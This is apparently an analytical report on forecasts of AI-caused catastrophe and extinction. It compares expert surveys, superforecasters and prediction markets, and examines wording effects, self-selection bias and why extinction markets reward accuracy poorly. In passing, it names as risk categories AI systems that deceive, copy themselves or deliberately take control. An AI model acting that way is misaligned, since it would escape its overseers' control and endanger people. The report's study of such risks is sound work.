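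The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they do now. The highest probability was 21.5% (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack or copying themselves. In a scenario with practical safety measures, the panel still put all 24 risks above 5%.

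This sounds as if the panel considers a disaster nearly certain. If the risks were independent, with 18 of them at 10% and the other six at 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%

But the risks overlap a lot. An AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. If the same few events accounted for all 24 probabilities, the total might be little more than 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a total, and we can't tell from their results where in this range it lies.

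The Delphi study's numbers are also means, which a few very worried people can pull up. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the mean was nearly twice the median. Saeri and colleagues warn that their probabilities summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. They also doubt that the examples for each level match, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who thought mainly about money or democracy could have a top-level outcome in mind without expecting anyone to die. The 21.5% therefore doesn't contradict the forecasts of LEAP's experts, who put the chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030 at 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. Those forecasts concern about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's threshold.

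### The numbers side by side

This table groups the forecasts by event. Forecasts in the same block are roughly comparable, except in the last block, where the thresholds differ too much.

| Group | Date | Event | Horizon | Median | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | | | |
| Tournament AI experts | Oct 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% | Some of the 89 experts |
| Tournament superforecasters | Oct 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 80 |
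| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | AI cuts population below 5,000 | 2100 | 2% | 76 |
| Manifold | June 2026 | AI wipes out humanity | 2100 | 14% (price) | 814 traders |
| **Extinction or disempowerment** | | | | | |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | Caused by AI | None | 5% | 1,321 |
| AI researchers | Dec 2024 | Caused by AI | None | 10% | At most 1,580 |
| AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | Any cause | 2100 | 25% | 59 |
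| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | Existential risk from AGI, if AGI arrives in the 2030s | Not available | 28% | Not available |
| **Death of at least 10% of humanity** | | | | | |
| Tournament superforecasters | Oct 2022 | Caused by AI | 2100 | 2.13% | 80 |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | Caused by AI | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | 277 in Wave 2 |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 and June 2026 | Caused by AI | 2100 | 9% (product of two medians) | 394 and 468 |
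| **Smaller disasters** | | | | | |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 62% | 277 in Wave 2 |
| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 70% | 58 in Wave 2 |
| LEAP public | May–June 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 2050 | 35% | 1,022 in Wave 2 |
| Delphi panel | Late 2025 | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | 272 |
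| Metaculus | 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion, from a malfunction | Before 2032 | 80% | Not available |

The comparison is loosest in the block on disempowerment. The researchers' question set no deadline and the safety leaders' question did not require AI to be the cause, so each group could count cases that the other question excluded. Respondents' own views about what counts as losing power probably matter more than either difference.

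### How much the wording matters

Even a perfectly matched definition would leave a problem, because the same people can give very different answers to questions that seem equivalent. The clearest example comes from the AI Impacts surveys and concerns the arrival of advanced AI. One question asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asks when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The answers give these years for a 50% chance:

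| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, they should be able to do every occupation sooner, because some tasks aren't part of anybody's job.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Thinking about concrete jobs may make full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have read "occupation"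 as including more physical work, or thought about when employers would actually replace people, although they were told to consider only what is feasible.

The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, respondents expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task in 17 years under the first format and 34 years under the second. Grace and colleagues can't tell which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally to get the headline year of 2047.

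Something similar happens with extinction. In 2023, AI Impacts also asked about extinction or disempowerment that results specifically from human inability to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question about AI advances (AI Impacts' *FAQ* covers the different wordings). The general question includes every case that the narrower one does, so its probability can't be lower. Different random subsets of respondents answered each version, so the inconsistency is between groups. The median can tip from 5% to 10%, which may exaggerate this difference too. Still, the narrower question describes how the disaster would happen, which may make it easier to imagine, as with Manifold's extinction markets.

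Members of the public are even more sensitive to wording. In research connected with the 2022 tournament, their median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one phrasing of the question and 1 in 15 million with another.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* goes further and argues that merely asking about extinction encourages apocalyptic answers. Another study offers some support for this. When more than 4,000 AI researchers named their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, as Portfolio notes. But someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still be more concerned about something that's already happening. The 2023 survey also asked researchers about good outcomes alongside bad ones. Of the 68.3% who thought good outcomes were more likely, almost half gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as extinction. So the concern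 remains when the question is more balanced, even if the exact percentage deserves little trust.

People often lose the exact wording of the survey questions when they quote the results. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), on the Washington state broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the researchers' median as a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The survey question also covers futures in which everybody survives but humanity has lost its power. Such mistakes also appear in academic work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the question about tasks as one about machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much easier standard than the one in the survey.

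LEAP had to correct an error of this kind in its own report, which had presented 23% as the experts' probability that AI progress would be rapid by 2030. A discussion under *Introducing LEAP* explains that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest description of reality. These two numbers could be far apart, because a forecaster who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" can also be sure that most of the panel won't.

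### What the groups agree on

Community forecasters and outside experts agree most clearly that faster progress makes AI more dangerous. LEAP's experts give five times the risk of catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress as under slow progress. Metaculus users put existential risk about three times higher if AGI arrives before 2030 than if it arrives after 2060. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of extinction by AI when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. Safety leaders who expect AGI sooner also tend to give higher risks, although that correlation is weak (−0.25). Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from different expectations about timing.

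Forecasters also agree that a catastrophe caused by AI would be unusually likely to kill everyone. The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was roughly ten times as likely to cause extinction. Metaculus users thought AI was the more likely cause of both catastrophe and near-extinction, but by a much wider margin for near-extinction. When the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risk, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, despite the superforecasters' low probabilities.

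It's less clear that experts are generally more pessimistic than superforecasters. They were in 2022, when they gave extinction eight times the probability that superforecasters did. In 2026, however, superforecasters gave the higher probability of a disaster with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters may just doubt the most extreme outcomes, which would fit their lower probability of extinction relative to catastrophe. The difference may also come from the four years between the two forecasts or the change of participants.

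The groups' opinions also overlap. A quarter of AI researchers gave a probability of at least 25%, the median among safety leaders, and a quarter of safety leaders gave 14% or less, not far from the researchers' median of 10%. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across all of LEAP's questions, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

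Where medians agree, it may be partly because people have read the same earlier estimates. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven, four of which were 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and thinks their answers probably echo published polls. Agreement between two groups on 5% is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached that figure independently.

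## How can self-selection of participants shift the probability?

People choose whether to forecast on Metaculus or trade on Manifold. If those who worry about AI are more likely to take part, the published probability will be higher than the typical view of the people the platform could have reached. This self-selection can make the probability several times higher even if every participant is honest.

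### How the bias builds up

Suppose that 80% of a population are sceptics, who give an AI catastrophe a 2% chance, and the other 20% are worriers, who give it a 30% chance. The mean belief is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%, and the median is 2%.

Now suppose that 1% of the sceptics and 10% of the worriers join a forecasting platform. Out of 10,000 people, that's 80 sceptics and 200 worriers. The participants' mean is

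(80 × 2% + 200 × 30%) / 280 = 22%

and their median is 30%. Nobody has changed their mind, but the mean has almost tripled and the median is 15 times as high.

A tenfold difference in participation can build up from several modest differences. People first have to hear of the platform, which is more likely if they read blogs and forums where AI risk is often discussed. Then they have to pick a question about AI over one about elections or sport. On a market, they also decide how much to stake, and people who care about the subject may stake more. Finally, they have to come back, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight and a market price follows the latest trades. If worriers count 1.8 times as much as sceptics at each of these four steps, the combined factor is 1.8⁴, or about 10.5.

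| Worriers' participation rate, compared with sceptics' | Participants' mean | Participants' median |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 7.6% | 2% |
| 1.5 times | 9.6% | 2% |
| 3 times | 14% | 2% |
| 5 times | 17.6% | 30% |
| 10 times | 22% | 30% |

The mean rises steadily with the factor. The median stays the same until the factor reaches four, when worriers outnumber sceptics on the platform, and then it jumps. Real beliefs are more spread out than in this example, so a real median would move more gradually. Even so, mild selection shifts a published median such as Metaculus' only a little, while strong selection can shift it a lot.

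For any distribution of beliefs, if r is a person's chance of taking part and p is the probability they believe,

participants' mean = population mean + covariance(r, p) / mean of r

So a low turnout doesn't bias the mean by itself. If 1% of everybody took part, regardless of their views, the covariance would be zero and the participants' mean would, on average, equal the mean for everybody. Adding participants in the same proportions doesn't remove the bias, so with 28,000 instead of the 280 above, the mean would still be 22%.

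### When a market price is an average of beliefs

On a prediction market, money counts instead of people. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, work out when the price equals the traders' average belief. In their simplest model, traders have logarithmic utility, which means that a doubling of wealth is worth the same to a poor trader as to a rich one. A trader with wealth y who believes the probability is q, and who faces a price of π, then buys

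x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

shares. If her belief is below the price, x is negative and she sells. Purchases and sales have to balance, so the sum of x over all traders is zero. The denominator is the same for everybody and drops out, which leaves

π = Σ yq / Σ y

The price is the participants' mean belief, weighted by wealth. If all 280 participants in the example are equally wealthy, the price is 22%. It rises to 27% if each worrier has three times as much money as each sceptic, and falls to 15% if the reverse is true.

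Wolfers and Zitzewitz were replying to an early version of Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), which assumes that traders are risk-neutral. A risk-neutral trader cares only about her expected winnings, so she spends her whole budget on whichever side she thinks is underpriced. The price then equals the share of the money held by people whose belief is above the price. If the whole population in the example trades with equal budgets, the price settles at 20%, because the worriers spend a fifth of the money on "yes" at 20 cents, the sceptics spend four-fifths on "no" at 80 cents, and both sides end up with the same number of shares. That is far above the mean belief of 7.6%, even though there is no self-selection.

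| | Whole population | Self-selected participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median belief | 2% | 30% |
| Mean belief | 7.6% | 22% |
| Price with logarithmic utility | 7.6% | 22% |
| Price with risk-neutral traders | 20% | 30% |
| Price with more cautious traders | 4.6% | 18% |

(The cautious traders in the last row have a relative risk aversion of 3. Logarithmic utility corresponds to 1.)

Under Manski's assumptions, a price of π shows only that the traders' mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π². If those assumptions hold for Manifold's 14% price on extinction by AI, the mean belief could be anywhere from 2% to 26%, and 86% of the money came from people who think the chance is below 14%.

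Wolfers and Zitzewitz call this a worst case, since few people bet everything they have on a small edge. In their simulations with moderately dispersed beliefs and ordinary caution, the price is typically within a percentage point of the mean belief. Gjerstad (*Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, 2004) independently argued that risk aversion and the spread of beliefs resolve most of Manski's puzzle. Manski accepts that different attitudes to risk give different results, and concludes that interpreting real prices is "a subtle matter".

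Wolfers and Zitzewitz are probably right about ordinary markets. But they warn that prices become less reliable near $0 and $1, when beliefs are very dispersed, and when something limits the volume of trade. Markets on extinction by AI tend to have all of these problems. Their prices are low, traders disagree by factors of ten or more, and many of the markets have almost no traders.

Even a perfect average of the traders' beliefs leaves out everyone who doesn't trade. Self-selection stops mattering only if enough better-informed traders bet against the biased price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz give the example of fans who bet on the Red Sox out of loyalty, which distorts the odds unless profit-seeking bettors take the other side. On an AI market, someone might similarly buy "yes" to show concern.

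Correcting the price can take a lot of money. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility knows the right probability is 7.6%, but the market price is 22%. If she has as much money as all the other traders combined, she lowers the price to 14.8%. To lower it to 10%, she needs five times as much money as they have. A less risk-averse trader could do it with less money. She also has to expect a payout, which is a special problem for bets on extinction.

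Market prices can be very accurate when bets settle every week. In a 2003 contest to forecast American football games, described by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, two mock entrants copied market prices and came seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000. One of the two markets used play money. Accurate traders also grow richer as bets settle, which gives them more weight in later prices. A market that can't settle until 2100 won't reward accuracy this way before then, although its traders may bring in mana they won on other questions.

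On Metaculus, a user who knows much more than everybody else can't gain extra influence by betting more, because the Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts. But she may be able to persuade other users in the comments.

### Who forecasts on AI questions

One test for self-selection is to compare the people who answer a platform's AI questions with its other users, and with similar people who never signed up. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket or Kalshi, or a demographic breakdown of their AI forecasters. Claims that these forecasters are mostly young, male, technical or already worried about AI may well be right, but the platforms' forecasts can't be adjusted for these traits without data on them.

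The Metaculus question about how severe an AI catastrophe would be provides some indirect evidence. Its median fell from 57% to 30% between December 2024 and November 2025, while the number of forecasters grew from 230 to 309. If we ignore the extra weight for recent forecasts, newcomers could have caused this fall without anyone changing their mind, though we don't know whether they did. The median of 309 forecasts is the 155th in order, so it would be 30% or less if all 79 newcomers and 76 of the earlier forecasters said 30% or less. Those 76 would be a third of the earlier group, which is plausible for a question with a median of 57%.

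On Manifold, Yudkowsky's market on extinction by AI before 2030 had a higher price than a similar market, perhaps because his readers found it more easily than other people did. The two markets also paid traders differently, so the gap is weak evidence of self-selection.

A self-selected crowd can give very different answers from a surveyed population. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience answered a version of the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was in the 40–60% range, compared with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% for AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection as one likely reason for the gap, but there were others. The audience weren't AI researchers, they chose from ranges instead of typing a number, the wording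 asked about "unimpeded" progress, and they answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. A crowd at an event about AI risk is also a more extreme case of self-selection than a platform where most users may have come for politics or sport.

### Researchers who don't answer surveys

A survey of AI researchers starts from a list of names, so the organisers know who didn't answer. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors and about 15% responded. Only about a tenth responded in the December 2024 round, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The obvious worry is that the 85% or 90% who didn't respond are those who think extinction by AI is nonsense.

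Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has responded to this criticism, mostly with data from 2023. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so few people could have accepted or ignored it because of their views about extinction. People could look at three pages of questions before answering any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked left without answering. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50, which should have attracted some people with no interest in the subject.

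People who work on AI safety probably responded more often. Grace says a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. If all of them had given the highest answers and AI Impacts removed them, the new median would be at about the 45th percentile of the original answers. On one of the extinction questions, that percentile was 5%, the same as the original median.

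Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about such machines only "a little" or "very little", for example because the subject had come up in conversation a few times. They also gave a median of 5%, and they are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of a passion for AI risk. They may still differ from equally uninterested colleagues who didn't respond, but their answers make it hard to argue that the 5% median is due to people who were already very worried about AI.

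The known demographic differences in response rates shift the survey's results in both directions. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher, so the survey would probably have looked more pessimistic if more of them had responded.

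Sceptics can also raise the average by deliberately staying away, just as worried people can by joining. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only 12 did so, and two named consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down or less attention to systemic problems. Twelve answers out of thousands of refusals are too few to show how common such concerns are. Grace thinks that even if they explained a tenth of refusals, the effect on the results would be small.

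Commenters on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) debated how large the bias could be. One critic thought AI Impacts should have written to a random 4,000 researchers and paid them more, say $100 each, to raise the response rate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he would be surprised if views about risk made people even twice as likely to respond. Response rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of about 1.5 at most. He estimated that if views about risk had an effect of that size and 40% of respondents seemed concerned, the true share might be 30% or 50%.

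Christiano's estimate is a judgement, but it seems reasonable for a survey with such a bland invitation. Correcting for selection of this size wouldn't make a worried profession look unworried, but it could easily change the headline median. In the December 2024 survey, only 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. If researchers with this view were 5% more likely to respond than their colleagues, their true share would be slightly below half and the true median would be below 10%. Grace's checks can't rule this out because they use data from the 2023 survey, which had a higher response rate.

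A low response rate isn't unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which predicts roughly 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar recent survey of AI researchers got 4%. More worryingly, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports its own 5% next to a median of 2% that Zhang and colleagues found on a similar question in a separate survey of machine learning researchers. The wording wasn't identical, so the gap may have nothing to do with who answered.

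### Who becomes an expert

A perfect response rate would remove the selection that happens after the invitations go out, but people also select themselves into a field. If worriers are ten times as likely as sceptics to make AI risk their career, the experts in the earlier example have a mean estimate of 22%, even if nothing they learn on the job changes their estimates.

Even if worried people are more likely to study AI risk, that alone doesn't show that their probabilities are too high. Nearly all vaccine researchers believe in vaccines, just as nearly all astrologers believe in astrology, and the vaccine researchers are right. People who study AI risk may also have become worried because they studied it. Separating the two effects would require asking people for their probabilities before they entered the field and again some years later.

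The two effects together look small among AI researchers generally. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who had thought less. The effects could be much larger among people who work on risk itself, and the way studies choose experts often makes this more likely.

For example, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament contacted groups that work on existential risk, academic departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They received hundreds of applications and chose the people with the most expertise. According to their working paper, about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44%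 of the experts had spent more than 200 hours on work related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

About half of the experts also dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed to spend months on unusual questions may have been the ones who took extinction most seriously. It's also possible that the busiest or most senior experts left, whatever their views.

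The eightfold gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters on extinction by AI may reflect more than the difference between knowledge and forecasting skill, because the groups also differed in their social circles and in how much they already cared about the problem.

Saeri and colleagues defined experts for their Delphi study of AI risks as people with substantial knowledge or experience of identifying, assessing or addressing harms from AI. People could qualify by working for at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI lab, a safety organisation or a policy think tank. The researchers invited 826 experts through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panel members came through channels without a known response rate. Someone who sees little danger in AI is unlikely to spend two years in AI governance,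 so the eligible experts were probably more worried than AI specialists in general, even before anyone declined to take part.

Self-selection also affects interviews by film-makers and journalists, on a smaller scale. SMARTmania describes a series in which the nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. Among those interviewed, Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda puts it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that its sample isn't representative. It used its own contacts, the people who agreed tended to have something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

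Enthusiasts also select themselves into AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This could raise or lower forecasts of catastrophe. People who believe in AI's potential may expect it to go well, but they may also expect powerful systems sooner, and forecasters generally consider early AGI more dangerous.

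### Which arguments people hear

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that selection also affects the arguments for AI risk. People who worry about AI have a reason to look for arguments that it's dangerous, write them up carefully and answer objections, while people who don't worry usually work on something else. A newcomer who reads the literature may therefore find a strong case for the danger and a few hasty replies, even if equally good arguments exist on both sides.

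Suppose there are ten equally strong arguments on each side, and each should change a reader's odds by a factor of 1.5. People worried about AI have found nine of theirs, but sceptics have found only three. A reader who starts at 1% and takes every published argument at face value multiplies her odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and ends up at about 10%. She would still be at 1% if she had seen all twenty arguments.

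Better sampling can't fix this, because a random sample of well-read people would have read the same unbalanced literature, as would the superforecasters in the tournament. Readers could allow for the unequal effort by giving less weight to the number of arguments on each side. But if an argument is sound and nobody can find a good reply, it should keep its full weight even if its author was looking for problems.

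There are two reasons to doubt that selection of arguments explains most of the concern. First, AI researchers who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have read much of the literature. It would be a coincidence if the films and headlines they have seen led them to exactly the same number. Second, people's financial interests can influence which arguments they make, and this can favor the opposite side. AI companies employ many of the people who know most about these systems, and the companies have an interest in reassuring the public. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

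Sempere's argument is more convincing when applied to people who have spent years in communities that discuss AI risk. Self-selection may explain part of the difference between the researchers' median of 10% and the safety leaders' 25%, but there's no good estimate of how much.

### Are superforecasters selected to say "no"?

Clancy (2024) notes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that the tournament's superforecasters had proved themselves on short-term questions. On many such questions, the safest answer may be that little will change, since a government usually survives the next three months and most threatened wars don't start by the deadline.

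Suppose one forecaster habitually gives change a 3% chance and another gives it 15%. On 100 questions where change happens 5 times, their Brier scores are 0.048 and 0.058, so the 3% forecaster does better and is more likely to become a superforecaster. If advanced AI belongs to a class of events where change happens 15% of the time, the scores are 0.142 and 0.128, and the 15% forecaster does better. Selecting people by their scores on the earlier questions would then favor the less accurate forecaster on advanced AI.

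This could explain why superforecasters give such low probabilities of extinction by AI, but the evidence is thin. Nobody seems to have published how often "no change" was the right answer on the questions that qualified them. If they expected little change, they would also have to forecast slow AI progress, and recently they haven't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts of when an AI model will succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. Superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026, the longest tasks AI could do at that success rate would be ones that take a human expert 3.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, and the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began. Superforecasters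 also gave smaller AI disasters a higher probability than experts did.

A general habit of betting on the status quo therefore can't be the whole explanation. Superforecasters might still apply it only to unprecedented events, such as extinction.

### How far the evidence goes

Self-selection probably makes forecasts of AI catastrophe higher than those the wider population of informed people would give. The evidence for this is fairly strong for groups that form around the subject, such as the Harvard audience and invited safety specialists, and moderate for the tournament's experts. It is weak for the AI Impacts surveys, where self-selection seems unlikely to explain all of the researchers' concern.

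It is reasonable to guess that self-selection biases the platforms' forecasts upward, but there is almost no direct evidence for this. In the worked example, a threefold difference in participation raises the mean from 7.6% to 14%, which happens to match Manifold's price for extinction by AI. But nobody knows whether the real factor is one, three or ten. The Metaculus median for human extinction is 1%, so if people who worry about extinction are overrepresented there, the typical person outside the platform must think it even less likely.

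A forecast biased relative to public or expert opinion may still be more accurate about AI. If the true chance of catastrophe in the example were 30%, the self-selected participants' 22% would be much closer than the population's 7.6%.

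## Do markets reward accuracy on questions about human extinction?

Biased participants matter less in a market if better-informed traders can profit by betting against them, but on questions about extinction they mostly can't. No one would be alive to collect on a "yes" share, and a "no" share pays so late that it's hardly worth buying.

### What the two shares are worth

In a market on extinction before 2100 that pays $1 per winning share, a trader who cares only about her own money values a yes share at nothing, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is 1% or 90%. If humanity survives, the share is worthless, and if it doesn't, she won't be alive to be paid. A sceptic who buys a no share for 90 cents is nearly certain to get $1 for it, but she has to wait about 73 years, so her gain is only 0.14% a year.

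The most she should pay for a no share depends on her probability of extinction, p, the return she could earn elsewhere, r, and the number of years left, T:

value of a no share = (1 − p) / (1 + r)^T

Global stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022, according to Vasco Grilo in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. With r at 5%, a sceptic who is sure that humanity will survive faces these numbers:

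| Years until payout | Yearly return on a no share bought at 90 cents | Most she would pay for a no share | Yes price above which she buys "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6% | 86 cents | 14% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 61 cents | 39% |
| 30 | 0.35% | 23 cents | 77% |
| 73 | 0.14% | 3 cents | 97% |

The price for extinction before 2100 could therefore be anywhere between 0% and 97% without giving a self-interested newcomer a reason to trade. (People who already own yes shares would want to sell them at any price.) The upper limit barely depends on how likely the newcomer thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% starts buying "no" when the yes price passes 97.2%, and someone who puts it at 30% starts at 98.0%.

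*Probability of AI-caused disaster* argues that traders will lean towards "no", because only a bet on that side can make a profit. Scrooge McDuck adds that even "no" is unattractive, because other markets offer better annual returns. Traders therefore have little or no financial reason to correct the price, whether they think it is too low or too high.

Some sceptics bet against extinction even when they could earn more elsewhere. In 2025, Manifold's two markets on extinction by AI before 2030 stood at 13% and 5%. With more than four years to go, a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere should have stopped buying "no" once the price fell to about 18%. Traders pushed the prices lower, perhaps because they wanted to correct a price they thought was silly, or because they had no better use for their mana.

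### Resale, play money, loans and interest

Traders can sell their shares before 2100. A trader who buys "yes" at 14 cents and sells it a year later at 20 cents makes 43%, and a trader who buys "no" at 86 cents and sells it at 93 cents makes 8%. Both have a reason to follow the news, but they are predicting next year's price. Someone who expects a frightening AI incident to raise the price of "yes" has a reason to buy it even if she thinks extinction is impossible.

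Resale also depends on buyers who don't care about the payout. If every trader were purely self-interested and knew that the others were too, nobody would want to be the last owner of a yes share, so nobody would buy one from the second-to-last owner, and so on back to the present. Yes shares still sell because some people buy them for other reasons, such as to show they are worried.

With play money, traders lose little by acting on those other reasons. A comment under the list of markets by Kendiukhov calls them "mana-weighted polls", which seems about right. A trader who gives up a few hundred mana to register her opinion loses nothing she could have spent on herself, so she may well be sincere. But the usual argument for trusting a market over a survey is that inaccurate traders lose money to accurate ones, and without those losses a market is a survey that gives richer respondents more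 weight.

An exchange could pay interest on the money that traders tie up. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that if $10 today will be worth $100 in 2050, a trader should only have to put down $10 for a $100 bet. Interest at the market rate would solve the sceptic's problem, because a "no" share would then be worth 1 − p to her however long she had to wait. It wouldn't solve the problem for the believer, who would be paid only after extinction. Another commenter replies that no payment after the end of the world could be worth as much to him as $50 is now.

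Loans have the same limitation. Suppose the exchange lends a trader the 14 cents she paid for a yes share until the market resolves. If humanity survives, she repays the 14 cents and her share is worthless. If humanity goes extinct, she gains nothing. The loan only postpones her loss, though she can use the 14 cents in the meantime.

### Questions that leave somebody to be paid

These problems depend on how many people the event kills. Suppose a trader thinks there's a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe and that she is as likely as anyone else to die in it. If we ignore the wait for payment and assume the exchange survives, a yes share is worth 27 cents to her if the catastrophe kills 10% of humanity, 1.5 cents if it kills 95%, and nothing if it kills everyone. A market on a global catastrophe can therefore work almost normally near the 10% threshold. It's less clear whether a market would work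 for a loss of human control that kills nobody, because the traders might not agree that it had happened and the exchange might no longer be free to pay them.

Markets on incidents, laws and public statements don't have these difficulties. *Manifold predicted the AI extinction statement and CAIS* is about a market that anticipated the 2023 statement on extinction risk organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Commenters there argue about whether insiders should be allowed to trade. One says that in a market meant to produce information, insider trading makes the price more accurate. That argument depends on traders being able to profit from correct bets. Another commenter there doubts that the market on extinction before 2030 can be valid, because a bet on "yes" can't make money whether or not extinction happens.

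People who disagree about AI have also made large private bets on economic growth. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At these stakes, both sides would break even on average if the probability of such growth were 20%. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes another such bet, which pays Karnofsky $5,000 if AI has had dramatic economic effects, good or bad, by the end of 2044.

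Even these bets are subject to distortion. Andrews and Farboodi note in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) that a payout would be worth nothing to investors after extinction, and could also be worth nothing if AI made everyone so rich that they needed nothing more. The second problem applies in a milder form to the growth bet. If MacAskill's side wins, an extra $240,000 will probably mean less to them than it would today, so they may need to put their chance of winning above 20% before the bet is attractive.

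McDuck hopes to estimate the chance of the worst outcomes from markets on smaller disasters. Pandemics, wars and financial crises often follow a power law, in which multiplying the damage by a given factor always divides the probability by the same amount. Suppose markets gave a 20% chance of 10,000 deaths from AI and a 5% chance of a million. A hundredfold increase in deaths then makes the event a quarter as likely, which implies a 1.25% chance of 100 million deaths and about a 0.3% chance of 10 billion, which is more than the world's population. The extrapolation assumes that extinction would be a very large accident. If it would instead come from AI systems that deliberately take control, smaller disasters may not help predict it.

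### Prices near 0% and 100%

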